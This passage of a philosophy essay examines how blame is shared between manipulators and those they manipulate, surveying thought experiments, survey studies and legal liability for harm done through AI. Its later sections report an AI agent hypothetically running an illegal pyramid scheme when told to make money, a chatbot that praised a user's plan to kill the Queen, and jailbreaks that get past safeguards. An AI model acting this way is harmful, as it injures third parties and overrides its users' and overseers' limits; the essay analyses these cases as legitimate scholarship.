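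So a lot depends on whether we start from ordinary cases or from cases of manipulation. Pereboom thinks it would be wrong to give ordinary cases special weight, though he admits that a compatibilist who does not share his intuitions is not irrational. McKenna answers that our intuitions developed together with our everyday practices of blaming, so they are a poor guide to remote-controlled brains. He also mentions real people whose values change radically in ways they neither foresaw nor controlled, such as some new parents and religious converts. We do not usually excuse a convert's crimes on the ground that he did not choose the experience that converted him.

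It may be better to start with the middle case, the upbringing, because it is the only one of the three manipulation cases that happens in real life, and people have some practice in judging it. But their judgments are divided. The Strasbourg judges disagreed about K.-H. W. after reading a great deal of evidence about his training, and one voted with the majority only hesitantly. That gives some support to McKenna's undecided observer, but not much to anyone who is certain that Plum is innocent.

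Some versions of the hard line are milder. McKenna has suggested that people who had their values implanted in adulthood are as responsible for what they do next as anyone else with those values, but are responsible for fewer things. An ordinary murderer may also be responsible for having become murderous, while someone whose murderous values were implanted is not. Montminy and Tinney argue that Plum in the button case is responsible but less to blame, because doing the right thing was harder for him than for most people. This is a form of mitigation, since the difficulty is in Plum's own situation.

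Harry Frankfurt, who takes the hardest line, holds that how freely someone acts depends on what is going on in his head at about the time he acts, not on the origin of the conditions that led him to choose. On this view, a Plum who acts on the same desires and thoughts as an ordinary murderer is just as responsible, whoever put them there.

This view does not excuse the scientists, who knowingly arranged a murder, so they and Plum can all be fully responsible for it, although none is solely responsible. Roxin reached a similar result for the commandant and the guard, but he could point out that the commandant had not needed to interfere with the guard's mind. On Frankfurt's view, the guard would be fully responsible even if the commandant had created every thought that led him to shoot.

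### How someone came by his values

Mele uses two other people to argue that the origins of a person's values matter. Chuck enjoys killing. When he was younger, he tortured animals but had some reservations about it, so he freely set out to get rid of those reservations and succeeded. He has now killed a homeless man. Sally was one of the kindest people on earth when she went to bed last night. While she slept, psychologists replaced her values with Chuck's. She wakes up wanting to kill her neighbour. The desire surprises her, but she sees that it fits everything she now values, and she kills him that afternoon.

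Frankfurt would have to treat Sally and Chuck alike, because their values and reasoning are the same when they kill. Many people think that only Chuck is to blame. If that is right, something about their pasts must matter, and the obvious difference is that Chuck worked to become what he is, while the psychologists bypassed Sally's judgment.

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza hold a related view, that a responsible person acts from a way of reasoning that responds to reasons and is his own. Whether it is his own depends partly on how he came to see himself as someone who acts and answers for his actions. Fischer uses this condition to separate Pereboom's cases. He thinks Plum is not responsible when the scientists press the button, but can be when they programmed him at the start of his life. Plum would presumably then also be responsible when his community trained him.

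Pereboom replies that someone who behaves badly after hearing that his team has lost is still reasoning in his own way. If his reasoning remains his own despite a sudden outside influence, it is hard to see why Plum's would not remain his own despite the button. Buckareff, in *Direct Manipulation Undermines Intentional Agency (Not Just Free Agency)*, argues that direct manipulation prevents the act from being an exercise of Plum's intentional agency at all. That would make Plum something like an innocent agent, but it would not help anyone whose indoctrinator used only lectures and books.

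Ernie's case is a harder problem for anyone who relies on bypassing. De Marco and Cyr point out that Diana finished her work before Ernie was born, so she cannot have bypassed capacities that he did not yet have. They also describe a general worry that whenever someone proposes a new condition for responsibility, an opponent can invent a manipulated person who meets it.

The historical reply also gives uneven results for indoctrination. The recruit is a little like Sally, because the leader replaced the attitudes he had at twenty. But the leader did this by teaching him over six years, so the recruit had some opportunity to object. A child born in the camp would never have had other values to replace, so the reply seems to make him more responsible than the recruit, which is difficult to accept. Someone could answer that values taught before a child can assess them are not really his own,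 but most kind and honest people learned their values the same way, and we still credit them for acting on them.

Another reply is that being subject to another agent's will itself significantly affects a person's freedom and responsibility. In *On the manipulator-focused response to manipulation cases*, De Marco and Cyr (2024) group together philosophers who hold this view. Of all the replies, this one comes closest to exclusion, because the excuse depends on another person being behind the act.

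Two changes to the stories count against this idea. In one, an electromagnetic storm turns a gentle woman called Natalie into a killer overnight. People who excuse Sally will probably excuse Natalie as well, although nobody manipulated her. Mele also suggests making Diana "stark raving mad", so that she is not responsible for anything. As with the insane trainer in the camp, it would be odd if her illness made Ernie guiltier.

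Some philosophers think that Diana and the psychologists distract us, because we see someone who is obviously to blame and wrongly infer that the other person isn't. Researchers have looked for this effect in surveys. The inference would be sound only if there were a limited amount of blame to divide between the two people.

### The pie

Michael Zimmerman attacked this assumption in his 1985 article "Sharing Responsibility". He noticed that people talk about responsibility as if it were a pie, so that each person's slice gets smaller as more people share it. Zimmerman denied that anyone's responsibility shrinks merely because others are responsible too. Philosophers who agree with him call the mistake the pie fallacy.

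They think that how responsible someone is for an outcome depends only on facts about him, the outcome and the connection between them, whether or not another person caused those facts. Suppose someone secretly gives a colleague a drug that makes him violent, and the colleague attacks a passer-by. The colleague is not responsible, because he had no control over what he did. The same would be true if he had swallowed the drug in an accident that was nobody's fault.

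A gunman shoots a man dead. In a second version of the case, another gunman, unknown to the first, shoots the man too. Their bullets strike at the same moment, and either would have killed him. The first gunman has done exactly what he did before, and his bullet was just as deadly. If responsibility for a death had a fixed total, his share would still fall because of the second gunman. Ten such gunmen would bear only a tenth each, and a murderer could reduce his own responsibility by recruiting others.

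Compensation has a fixed total, so the more one wrongdoer pays, the less the others owe. Suppose a businessman hires someone to kill a rival, and the rival's family loses 100,000 euros as a result. A court could order the killer to pay 60,000 and the businessman 40,000. The killer pays 40 per cent less than if he had acted alone, because the family cannot recover more than it lost. But being hired does not make him 40 per cent less guilty. He still agreed to kill a stranger for money, planned the murder and carried it out. If the police later find a second businessman who paid half the fee, the court may have to recalculate what everyone owes, but the discovery does not change what the killer did.

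Something similar may apply to self-defence. If the only way to stop a threat is to kill one of the two people responsible for it, it seems right to choose the one who is more responsible. What each has to suffer therefore depends partly on how responsible the other is. It is natural to compare them, because somebody has to bear the harm. Guilt isn't a harm that somebody has to bear, so there is no need to treat it as a fixed amount to be divided between them.

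The same reasoning explains a puzzle about people who intervene. Suppose a man lights the fuse of a bomb outside his enemy's house, and the fuse goes out. Another of the victim's enemies walks past and relights it, and the explosion kills the victim. The bomber seems less responsible for the death than if the fuse had stayed lit. He would seem less responsible in the same way if lightning had relit it. Since lightning cannot bear responsibility, the difference does not seem to be explained by the second man taking some of the bomber's responsibility from him.

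If a common-law court treats the camp's leader as an accomplice because the recruit freely chose to shoot, it may be right about how the leader caused the death. But it does not follow that the recruit's guilt reduces the leader's.

### What can be said for dividing blame

Defenders of division have better examples than the ten gunmen. Suppose that two gunmen shoot a victim who is so tough that it takes both bullets to kill him. Zimmerman thought that each gunman would still be as responsible as if he had acted alone, because every killing depends on other conditions, such as the victim not wearing a bulletproof vest. But other philosophers who reject the pie accept that each gunman is less responsible here. The lack of a vest is part of the normal background, whereas the second bullet was a cause of the death, so each gunman contributed only part of what killed the victim.

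Each gunman may be as much to blame as a lone murderer, even if each is less responsible for the death. If the second gun had gone off by accident on a shelf, the first gunman's contribution would have been the same, but there would have been nobody to share the blame with. Both men also believed that one bullet would be enough to kill.

A stronger case for division comes from manipulation that only partly causes the decision. Suppose murder takes 15 of Pereboom's units and Plum's own character supplies 10, so the scientists add 5. In another version, his character supplies only 3 and they add 12. The second Plum is plausibly less to blame, because less of his decision came from him. The total is always 15, so the more the scientists contribute, the less Plum contributes. Someone could say that six years in a camp work the same way, so the more of the hatred came from the leader, the less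 came from the recruit.

This connection between them is real and probably explains much of the appeal of division. But the 15 units measure the causes of the decision, not the blame for it. If a brain tumour had supplied the 5 units, Plum would still have supplied 10, and there is no reason to blame him more because a tumour cannot be guilty. The scientists' blame is not proportional to the units either. If they add 5 units knowing that 5 will be enough to get White killed, they seem about as guilty as if they had added 12.

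In 2004 the computer scientists Hana Chockler and Joseph Halpern proposed a way to measure responsibility in groups. On their measure, a person's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other things that would have to change before the outcome depended on him. If nine people vote unanimously for a motion, four would have to switch before any remaining vote in favour became decisive, so each voter's responsibility is 1/5. If the motion passes by five votes to four, every vote in favour is already decisive, so each of the five has a responsibility of 1.

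The formula matches the feeling that responsibility is more diffuse in a large majority. But the total responsibility is not fixed, since the nine voters' shares add up to 1.8 and the five voters' shares add up to 5. The formula also gives an awkward result for Roxin's camp of a hundred guards, 99 of whom would obey. The prisoner's death would depend on the guard who shoots him only if the other 98 willing guards also refused, so the guard's responsibility would be 1/99. This repeats Eichmann's argument that the crimes would have happened anyway, and expressing it in numbers does not make it more convincing.

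### Who may blame the follower

Even if the follower is still to blame, it may seem wrong for the indoctrinator to reproach him. Philosophers call this a question of standing, meaning whether a particular person is in a position to blame someone who may well deserve it. In *A Unified Account of the Moral Standing to Blame*, Todd quotes an example from the philosopher G. A. Cohen. A Nazi officer cannot condemn a subordinate for obeying his orders, even if the subordinate ought to have disobeyed and accepted death, although other people can.

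Todd had earlier used standing to argue against compatibilism, in *Manipulation and Moral Standing*. He imagined God writing a script for the whole world and causing everyone to follow it. It would be very strange for God to blame Ernie for a murder that God had written into the script. Todd thought the best explanation was that Ernie is not responsible at all. A compatibilist has to say instead that Ernie is to blame but God lacks the standing to blame him, and Todd argued that this explanation fails.

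King's *Manipulation Arguments and the Moral Standing to Blame* (2015) gives a good reason to doubt this. If Ernie were not blameworthy, it would be wrong for anyone to blame him, but God's blame seems wrong in a way that other people's does not. King attributes this to God's involvement. He compares it with Shakespeare's Iago, who deceives Othello into killing Desdemona and cannot then fairly blame him for it, though Othello may be no less guilty. King writes that responsibility for wrongdoing is "not a zero-sum affair". McKenna's *Resisting Todd's moral-standing zygote argument* also defends compatibilism against Todd, arguing that incompatibilism is not the best explanation of the manipulator's lack of standing.

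Philosophers disagree about what takes away someone's standing to blame. King thinks even innocent involvement can be enough. He imagines Charlie taking Linus, who is trying to lose weight, to dinner at a restaurant next to an excellent ice cream shop. Charlie may have done nothing wrong, but he is badly placed to scold Linus for going into the shop afterwards.

Todd, in *Does God have the moral standing to blame?*, answers that a critic's involvement in a wrong matters only when it shows that he does not really hold the values he appeals to. He describes two Nazi commanders who each order a soldier called Thomas to check a fence and raise the alarm if he sees prisoners escaping. Thomas raises the alarm, and the prisoners are caught and killed. Steffen, a typical commander, wanted this to happen. Jonas secretly opposes the regime and chose Thomas because he expected him to let the prisoners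 go. In Todd's view, Jonas can blame Thomas despite having given the order, but Steffen cannot.

Todd's example is persuasive about Jonas. The disagreement between Todd and King hardly matters for most indoctrinators, who, like the leader of the camp, both caused the wrongdoing and approved of it. The two accounts might differ about a leader who later condemns himself for the killing as an atrocity. He could perhaps regain his standing to blame the recruit on Todd's account, but he would still be implicated on King's. King's view seems closer to what most people would feel, because the recruit could reasonably expect an apology before a reproach.

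If exclusion is right, the recruit has no blame left, so the shopkeeper's widow has no more right to blame him than the leader does. If the leader has only lost his standing to blame the recruit, the widow can still blame the recruit as much as he deserves. Heinz Kessler could hardly have reproached W. and H. for shooting Michael S., since he had helped make the policy they were carrying out. That did not prevent a court in reunified Germany from convicting them. An East German court would have been in a more awkward position, because the state had trained its guards to shoot and rewarded them for it.

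King begins his article with an old television advertisement in which a father asks his son where he learned to take drugs, and the boy shouts that he learned it by watching him. That is a good answer to the father, but a teacher who has never taken drugs could ignore it. The recruit can also tell the leader that he only did what the leader taught him. If he says the same to the widow, he has to mean something else, such as that the teaching left him unable to see what he was doing or to refuse. That would be an excuse, and its truth depends on the recruit's own mind.

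## Experiments on how people blame the manipulator and the manipulated

Philosophers who call Professor Plum innocent or Ernie guilty often rely on their own intuitions. Psychologists and some philosophers have tested other people's intuitions by writing short stories in which one person brings another to do wrong, and asking readers how much each is to blame. In several of these experiments, the follower's situation stays the same and only the other person's intentions change. Coexistence implies that this change should not affect the follower's blame, but readers blame him less when someone wanted him to do wrong. It is less clear whether they think the blame has moved to someone else.

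### A famine caused on purpose

In *Manipulating morality*, Phillips and Shaw (2015) gave 78 American adults a story set in a small Eastern European country in the 1950s. The government destroys farm machinery and sets fire to food stores, and the cities run out of food. Some industrial workers hear on the government news channel that a village has a surplus, so they raid the village, steal the food and kill innocent people. Some participants read that the government had planned all of this to start a war. The others read that it had destroyed the food by mistake while trying to make the country richer. Neither version suggests that the workers knew what the government intended.

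Participants then rated how strongly they agreed that the workers should be blamed, with higher numbers meaning more blame. The average was 5.32 when the famine was an accident and 4.35 when it was a plot. The difference is about 0.6 standard deviations, which psychologists usually call medium-sized. The rating for blaming the government rose from 5.05 when the famine was an accident to 6.27 when it was a plot.

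This result is consistent with division. The workers' rating fell by about one point and the government's rose by slightly more, so the total was nearly the same in both versions (10.4 and 10.6). But the ratings would also change this way if the plot made the government more wicked and, for an unrelated reason, made the workers seem less in control. An experiment in which both ratings change at once cannot distinguish between these explanations.

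In their next study, Phillips and Shaw tried to keep the government's blame constant. All 334 participants read that the government had caused the famine on purpose, to make the workers attack a village called Shaki. In one version the workers attacked Shaki, and in the other they attacked Nobi, a village on the opposite side of the country. Participants blamed the workers less when they did what the government wanted (a rating of 3.89) than when they did not (4.27), even though the government's blame rating was almost identical in the two versions (6.05 and 6.01).

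This is the right kind of design, but the effect is small (about 0.2 standard deviations) and the story has a flaw. In both versions the workers hear that Shaki has food. If they raid Nobi, they kill people in a village they were never told had food. Some readers may have blamed them more for this because they had less of an excuse, regardless of what the government wanted.

Phillips and Shaw describe an older experiment by Lagnado and Channon in which a woman gives her sick husband an overdose and calls an ambulance, but the ambulance centre deliberately ignores the call and he dies. The overdose is accidental in some versions and meant to kill him in others. Participants blamed the centre no less when the wife meant to kill him, which suggests that blame does not simply move to whoever else is guilty. Phillips and Shaw point out that she wanted her husband dead but never intended the centre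 to ignore her call, whereas the government in their own experiment wanted the workers to do exactly what they did.

### Control or guilt

They argue that a manipulator's intention changes what people think caused the follower's act. When the government wants the raid, readers are more inclined to say that the government "made" the workers attack, so they blame the workers less.

To test this, they gave each of 405 people one of four stories and also asked whether the third party had made the follower act and whether the third party had acted wrongly. They then used mediation analysis, which estimates how much of an effect runs through another judgment. Answers to the first question accounted for roughly two thirds of the fall in the follower's blame, and answers to the second accounted for almost none of it. They found the same pattern in a smaller study of 189 people, who were also asked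 whether the third party should be blamed.

In a final study of 300 people, participants were no more likely to say that the workers' situation had caused the raid when the government had created that situation on purpose. This counts against the possibility that readers assumed a deliberate famine was more severe.

Mediation analysis is weaker evidence than it sounds, because the researchers did not control participants' beliefs about causes. A participant who already felt sorry for the workers could say afterwards that the government had made the workers do it. Phillips and Shaw tested this reverse explanation in one study and narrowly rejected it.

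Still, taken with the ambulance case, their results suggest that readers respond to the government's control more than to its guilt. Ordinary mitigation doesn't explain this, since the workers are equally hungry in both versions. Displacement doesn't clearly explain it either, because it depends on somebody else being guilty. A cleaner test would keep the plot to cause the famine but remove the guilt, for instance by making the dictator who planned it insane. If readers respond to control, they should blame the workers as little as before, but if they had shifted some of the blame to the dictator, they should now blame the workers more. Neither Phillips and Shaw nor the researchers who later ran a larger set of experiments tested this version.

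### A drug in the coffee

Those later experiments separate the features of manipulation that the famine story combines. Murray and Lombrozo (2017), in *Effects of Manipulation on Attributions of Causation, Free Will, and Moral Responsibility*, ran seven experiments, each with 480 people and the same six stories. In one story, a man called Cedric is having breakfast outside a Manhattan bistro when a tourist at the top of a skyscraper drops a pill into a businessman's coffee. The drug makes the businessman desperately want to kill someone, so he jumps up and knocks the table into Cedric, who hits his head and dies. The tourist planned all this because he dislikes New Yorkers. In the comparison version, a pigeon drops a nut into the coffee, and the businessman kills Cedric because he would rather do that than be scalded.

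Participants rated each character's moral responsibility, free will, blame and causal role from 1 to 7, and the researchers averaged the four ratings. Across the stories, characters in the businessman's position scored 5.74 when an animal or object had started the events, and 3.52 when a person had manipulated them with a drug or something similar. The drop is very large, but the two versions differ in almost every respect.

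The other six experiments therefore add one feature at a time. The businessman's rating did not reliably change with whether a human or a pigeon dropped the nut, whether the human dropped it deliberately, or whether he foresaw what would follow. The rating fell a little when the tourist wanted to make the businessman jump. When the businessman meant to kill Cedric, it fell a little further if the tourist also wanted Cedric dead. It fell by far the most when the tourist used the drug instead of splashing hot coffee, although he wanted the same death in both versions.

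Murray and Lombrozo call this last feature bypassing. The businessman who fears the hot coffee still weighs up what to do, even if he does it badly, whereas the drug gives him a desire he did not reach by thinking.

| Experiment | What changed | Follower's rating | Manipulator's rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phillips and Shaw, first study | Famine by accident → on purpose | 5.32 → 4.35 | 5.05 → 6.27 |
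| Phillips and Shaw, second study | Workers attack another village → the intended one | 4.27 → 3.89 | 6.01 → 6.05 |
| Murray and Lombrozo, sixth experiment | Manipulator only foresees the death → intends it | 5.44 → 4.87 | 5.13 → 6.11 |
| Murray and Lombrozo, seventh experiment | Manipulator changes the surroundings → bypasses the mind | 5.42 → 3.63 | 5.90 → 6.50 |

(The rows for Murray and Lombrozo cover stories in which the follower also intended the death.)

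In the last row, the follower's blame falls by 1.8 points and the manipulator's rises by only 0.6. If people were dividing a fixed total of blame, the two changes would be equal, though the manipulator's rating was already near the top of the scale and could not have risen by much more than a point. Mitigation explains the result more easily, since a drugged man's judgment is worse than a frightened man's, whoever supplied the drug.

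But one finding does favour the idea that people divide blame between the two. Murray and Lombrozo also tested whether the businessman's intentions affected the tourist's rating. In one experiment, where the tourist only wanted to fluster the businessman, the tourist's rating was 5.43 when the businessman foresaw Cedric's death and 4.95 when he wanted it. The businessman's decision could not change what the tourist had already done, so control over the other person cannot explain the difference. Except where the tourist used a drug, the businessman's intentions affected the tourist's rating about as much as the tourist's intentions affected the businessman's.

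Their explanation is that people ask how firmly the outcome depends on each person's intentions. Someone determined to kill Cedric would probably find another way if the table missed, so the death depends less on anybody else. This divides influence over the outcome, which may have a fixed total, like the units of selfishness that the scientists gave Plum, even if blame does not. Readers who confuse influence with blame would then divide blame too, at least slightly. In these experiments the effect was usually about half a point on a seven-point scale, whereas bypassing lowered ratings by nearly two points.

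Six years of teaching in the camp fall somewhere between splashing coffee and giving someone a drug. None of the experiments used a story like this, so they do not show how much of the large effect would apply to the recruit.

### Bill and Dr Z

One earlier study, Sripada's *What Makes a Manipulated Agent Unfree?* (2011), does use a long upbringing. In its story, Dr Z, an expert in indoctrination, hates a woman called Mrs White. He takes a baby called Bill from an orphanage and arranges the main events of Bill's childhood so that he will grow up wanting to kill Mrs White. As an adult, Bill thinks calmly about what he wants, kills her and wholeheartedly approves of having done it. In the comparison version, another family adopts Bill before Dr Z can start, and Bill comes to hate Mrs White by chance.

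Of the 240 participants, 91 per cent of those who read the comparison version agreed that Bill had killed her of his own free will, compared with 36 per cent of those who read the version with Dr Z. Participants also rated whether Bill was morally responsible, from 1 (strongly agree) to 7 (strongly disagree). The average was 1.49 without Dr Z and 3.16 with him. Since 4 is the midpoint, people on average still leaned towards holding the indoctrinated Bill responsible. Many of them apparently thought that he was not acting freely but was responsible for the murder anyway.

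Sripada thinks readers excuse Bill when they imagine that his upbringing damaged him in one of two ways. It may have left him misinformed or uninformed, for example believing lies about Mrs White or not knowing peaceful ways to settle a quarrel. Or it may have covered up his "deep self", the values he really holds. Together these two judgments accounted for 82 per cent of Dr Z's effect on judgments of freedom.

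He then gave another 120 people the indoctrination story with an extra paragraph saying that Bill had learned about right and wrong, knew the truth about Mrs White and was not under an irresistible impulse. Now 66 per cent said that Bill had acted of his own free will. Dr Z's plan and wickedness had not changed, so readers were evidently responding to what they learned about Bill. This is the best evidence in these studies that people can treat indoctrination as mitigating.

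However, two of the three questions about Bill's deep self also mention Dr Z. Participants who agreed with one of them, that Bill killed "only because Dr. Z wanted him to", could have meant that the murder went against Bill's true values, or just that Dr Z controlled him, which is closer to the explanation that Phillips and Shaw prefer. The study also cannot show whether blame moved from Bill to Dr Z, because Sripada asked participants how much they blamed each of them but left those answers out of the analysis.

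*It was all a cruel angel’s thesis from the start*, by Cova, reports that Gunnar Björnsson rejected the deep self explanation partly because answers about the deep self account for only some of the effect. Cova replies that we should expect this when the questions are metaphorical and people have limited insight into their own judgments. He also proposes a better test. People tend to believe that others are good deep down, so they should more readily accept that a good deed came from someone's true values. If the deep self matters, manipulation should reduce Bill's perceived responsibility less when Dr Z raises him to save Mrs White than when Dr Z raises him to kill her. A pilot study supported this prediction.

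If that is right, people are lenient towards indoctrinated wrongdoers partly because they are optimistic about human nature. They assume that the real Bill would never have wanted this. That assumption is harder to defend for someone like the child born in the camp, who never had other values.

Adam Feltz tested Pereboom's four cases in 2013, and people's ratings differed across all four. According to Murray and Lombrozo, the average rating fell on the side of denying responsibility only when the manipulation was direct and intentional, and not when the agent had been brought up in a selfish community. Feltz also found that a brain tumour reduced the responsibility people assigned significantly less than a manipulator who intended the result did.

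The tumour case matters because the argument against dividing blame relies on treating natural and human causes alike, and Feltz's participants did not. But a tumour, unlike a scientist, has no plan and cannot be guilty, so the result does not show which of these differences people were responding to. Testing the case of the insane dictator, who has a plan but is not guilty, would separate the two here as well.

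Readers also disagree, which averages tend to hide. In three experiments, Taylor and Maranges (2020, *Are the folk historicists about moral responsibility?*) found that a substantial number of people did not hold someone responsible if he had been manipulated in the past. Readers' answers may depend on how unusual the manipulated person is. *The Four-Case Argument and the Existential/Universal Effect* proposes that we excuse Plum partly because he is the only person in his world who has been manipulated. If so, people might excuse K.-H. W., the East German guard, less readily, since thousands of other recruits had gone through the same training.

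### Blame for AI systems and the companies behind them

In some of Murray and Lombrozo's stories, a robot or another non-human thing takes the businessman's place. When a murderer acted through a robot, an animal or an object, participants gave the murderer an average rating of 6.59 and the thing he used 2.06. The murderer's rating was slightly lower, at 6.33, when he acted through a person who also wanted to kill. So people treated these robots much like the boy with the vial of poison. But the robots had no goals and caused the deaths by accident, so they are a poor model for an AI system that plans.

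People are more willing to blame an AI system that seems to make decisions. In a 2021 study of bail decisions, Lima and colleagues found that participants blamed an AI system about as much as a human who did the same task. In *Playing the Blame Game with Robots* (2021), Kneer and Stuart described to participants an AI system that risks poisoning people with a new fertiliser. When the system was more sophisticated, participants were more willing to blame it and to say it knew about the risk, and they tended to blame its human user less.

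Joo's *It's the AI's fault, not mine* (2024) helps explain such shifts. Participants blamed an AI system more when they thought of it as having a human-like mind. They also blamed the company less if Joo asked them to divide blame among everyone involved, but not if they rated each party separately.

When people have to divide 100 points between a model and its developer, they must take points from one to give them to the other, even if they think both are fully to blame. Separate ratings let them blame both fully, and with these Joo found no sign that blaming the AI led people to blame the company less. Kneer and Stuart's result suggests the opposite, but it concerned a user, who may have had good reason to trust a more capable system, whereas a developer who built that capability doesn't have that excuse.

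None of these experiments tested a model whose developer had deliberately trained it to pursue a harmful goal. They mostly involve a system that makes a bad decision while doing its job, so we can learn little from them about a developer in the indoctrinator's position. A direct test could be based on the famine story. Every participant would read about the same model causing the same harm, but the developer would have instilled the harmful goal on purpose in one version and by accident in another. In a third version, the developer could have acted on purpose but been insane. Participants would rate the model and the developer separately.

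The existing theories make different predictions about such a test. If readers respond to control, they should blame the model less when its developer wanted the harm. If they respond to the deep self, their blame should depend largely on whether they think the model had other values before the harmful training. A model that had a harmful goal from the start would have no better self for the training to cover up, so readers might excuse it less than one a developer later corrupted.

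### From what people judge to what is justified

Nearly all the figures on manipulated people come from Americans who answered questions on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. These participants read a few paragraphs about strangers and had nothing at stake. Murray and Lombrozo also excluded another 121 to 202 people from each experiment, mostly for failing a comprehension question or answering from an internet address already in the data. That is sensible with stories this complicated, but it means the results describe fairly careful readers.

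Small changes in a story can also reverse the majority view. *Do we have (in)compatibilist intuitions?* (Inarimori, Honma and Miyazono, 2024) reviews experiments about a universe in which earlier events completely cause every decision. When researchers asked in general terms whether anyone there could be fully responsible, 86 per cent of participants said no. When they described a man there who burns his wife and three children to death, 72 per cent said he was fully responsible. Kneer and Stuart's participants read about fertiliser and Sripada's read about a murder, so it would be unwise to compare the sizes of the two studies' effects.

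Even a large and reliable effect would show only how people assign blame, and they may be doing it badly. The workers in the famine story see empty shops and hear a news report. They don't know whether someone in the government wanted them to kill, and could not have acted on that fact, so it is hard to see why it should make the killing any less their fault. Being used for someone else's purpose may be a wrong done to the workers, and so a reason for sympathy, but we can sympathize with them and still blame them fully for what they did.

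The effect could still matter in court. Phillips and Shaw apply it to entrapment, the defence that a government agent induced someone to commit a crime he would not otherwise have committed. Their results suggest that jurors would judge a defendant more harshly if the police had created the temptation by accident than if they had done so deliberately. Like the readers of the famine story, the jurors who thought Lee Malvo's role did not deserve death may have been reacting to the fact that somebody else had wanted him to kill.

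## Criminal and civil law on harm done through an AI

Survey participants may blame a robot, but no court has yet convicted one. When an AI system does harm, lawyers look for a person or company to hold liable. They often rely on the claims that a machine's autonomy does not excuse its maker and that a machine can never be culpable. These claims are easy to confuse, but either can be accepted without the other. If a model could be culpable, its developer might still be fully liable, just as John Muhammad was guilty even though Lee Malvo was too. A developer might also escape liability even if no model can be culpable, because he neither wanted the harm nor could have foreseen it.

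In 2024, a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the chatbot on its website gave him wrong information about fares for bereaved relatives. The tribunal understood the airline to be arguing that the chatbot was a separate legal entity, responsible for its own actions. It called this a remarkable submission and held the airline responsible because the chatbot was simply part of its website. The tribunal did not have to consider whether a more capable system could itself be to blame.

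### Hallevy's three models

The Israeli criminal lawyer Gabriel Hallevy proposed three ways of applying criminal law to AI in *The Criminal Liability of Artificial Intelligence Entities* (2010). Kingston summarises them in *Artificial Intelligence and Legal Liability* (2018).

In the first model, the AI is an innocent agent, and the programmer or user who directs it commits the crime through it. Kingston compares this to a man who orders his dog to attack somebody. The man is guilty of the attack, and his guilt doesn't depend on what the dog deserves.

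The second model comes from the law on accomplices. In some American states, a person who helps with one crime is also liable for a further crime that was its natural and probable consequence. If a man helps to plan an armed robbery and his partner shoots the cashier, the planner may be liable for the shooting. Hallevy's example for AI is a robot in a Japanese motorcycle factory. In his telling, the robot wrongly identified a worker as a threat to its mission, killed him by pushing him into another machine, and then resumed its work.

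This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the man in the robbery had already joined a criminal scheme and the people who built the factory robot had not. Kingston accepts that they probably could not be convicted of a crime that requires knowledge. They could be convicted only of offences for which negligence is enough, or of strict liability offences, which require no guilty state of mind.

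Hallevy's third model makes the AI itself liable. A crime usually requires both an act and a state of mind. It is easy to say that a machine acted but hard to say that it had the required state of mind, so the model works best for strict liability offences such as speeding, which require no proof of one. If a self-driving car breaks the speed limit, Hallevy thinks the law might convict the program that was driving. But a strict liability conviction does not imply that anyone was culpable, so we learn little about blame from these cases. Kingston adds that direct liability would raise the question of defences. A malfunctioning program might have a defence similar to insanity, and a program infected with a virus might have one similar to intoxication.

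Hallevy wrote that the three models are not alternatives and that a court could combine them, so an AI's liability would coexist with that of the people behind it rather than replace it. But the first model requires the AI to be innocent and the third requires it to be guilty, so a court cannot apply both to the same AI for the same act unless it accepts that there can be a perpetrator behind the perpetrator. Hallevy's own example avoids this problem by using two AIs. One programs the other to commit an offence, so the first is directly liable and the second is its innocent agent.

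### Harm that no human intended

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" for harm done by a learning machine whose behaviour its manufacturer could neither predict nor control. Robert Sparrow applied a similar idea to autonomous weapons in *Killer Robots* (2007). He argued that a war can be fought justly only if somebody can fairly be held responsible for the deaths in it. If a weapon really chooses its own targets, he thought, its programmers cannot be responsible, any more than parents are responsible for their adult children's actions. Its commanding officer cannot be responsible either, because he did not choose the target. The machine cannot be responsible because nobody can punish it. Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be wrong.

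Sparrow compared autonomous weapons with child soldiers. A child soldier is independent enough that his commander does not fully control what he does, but not mature enough to bear full responsibility for it. Sparrow thought a machine could similarly be too autonomous for its user to be responsible for its choices, but not autonomous enough to be responsible for them itself.

In the cases of Germain Katanga and Joseph Kony, the judges treated the violent training of children as a source of the commander's control over the crime, which suggests a different view of the commander. There is a gap in his liability only when a child does something he neither wanted nor expected. Even then he is guilty of a crime, because using children under fifteen to fight is a war crime whatever they do in battle. Lawmakers could treat some AI systems the same way by making it an offence to deploy a system whose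 behaviour nobody can predict.

*The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) looks for similar gaps in English law. It considers an AI agent (a system that pursues a goal with little supervision) that commits crimes by hiring people on online labour platforms. In one scenario, a user tells an agent to "make me lots of money". The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people to register the company and run its meetings. The user never wanted a crime, the developer did not foresee one, and the people hired may not know what they are part of. The agent is not a legal person, so it cannot be guilty either.

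Krook asks whether the user, the agent, the developer and the hired humans would be liable in each of five such scenarios. Of his 20 answers, one is a clear yes, for a user who deliberately sets an agent to commit a crime. Ten depend on what somebody knew, intended or neglected, and nine are no.

These figures make the gap look larger than it is. Five of the nine negative answers concern the agent itself, which Krook counts once in every scenario. A burglar's crowbar is not liable either, but that leaves no gap if the burglar goes to prison. There is a gap only when no human can be held responsible for the crime, which is a serious possibility in the pyramid scheme and when the user has hidden his identity.

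Krook is fairly pessimistic about convicting developers. If a user jailbreaks a model, tricking it into ignoring its safeguards, the developer can argue that the user's act broke the chain of causation. Krook would allow this defence only against sophisticated attacks, since otherwise a developer could benefit from weak safeguards. A developer who foresaw cyberattacks and built no safeguards at all might be criminally negligent, but English courts are reluctant to punish people for failing to act. They have convicted a passenger who could have stopped the driver, but Krook points out that a developer, unlike a passenger, is not physically with the user.

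He also describes a real case in which an AI played something like the indoctrinator's role. In December 2021 Jaswant Singh Chail told a chatbot he called Sarai that he was an assassin, and it replied that it was impressed. When he said his purpose was to kill the Queen, it called this "very wise". Police later arrested him carrying a crossbow in the grounds of a royal residence. The judge who sentenced him in 2023 accepted that the chatbot's encouragement was part of why he acted.

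Krook thinks a human who had written Sarai's messages would probably have been guilty as an accessory, because very little encouragement is enough under English law. Nobody was held responsible for Sarai's part. This did not increase Chail's blame, which depended on his plan, his mental illness and how far the flattery had affected him.

### Punishing the machine

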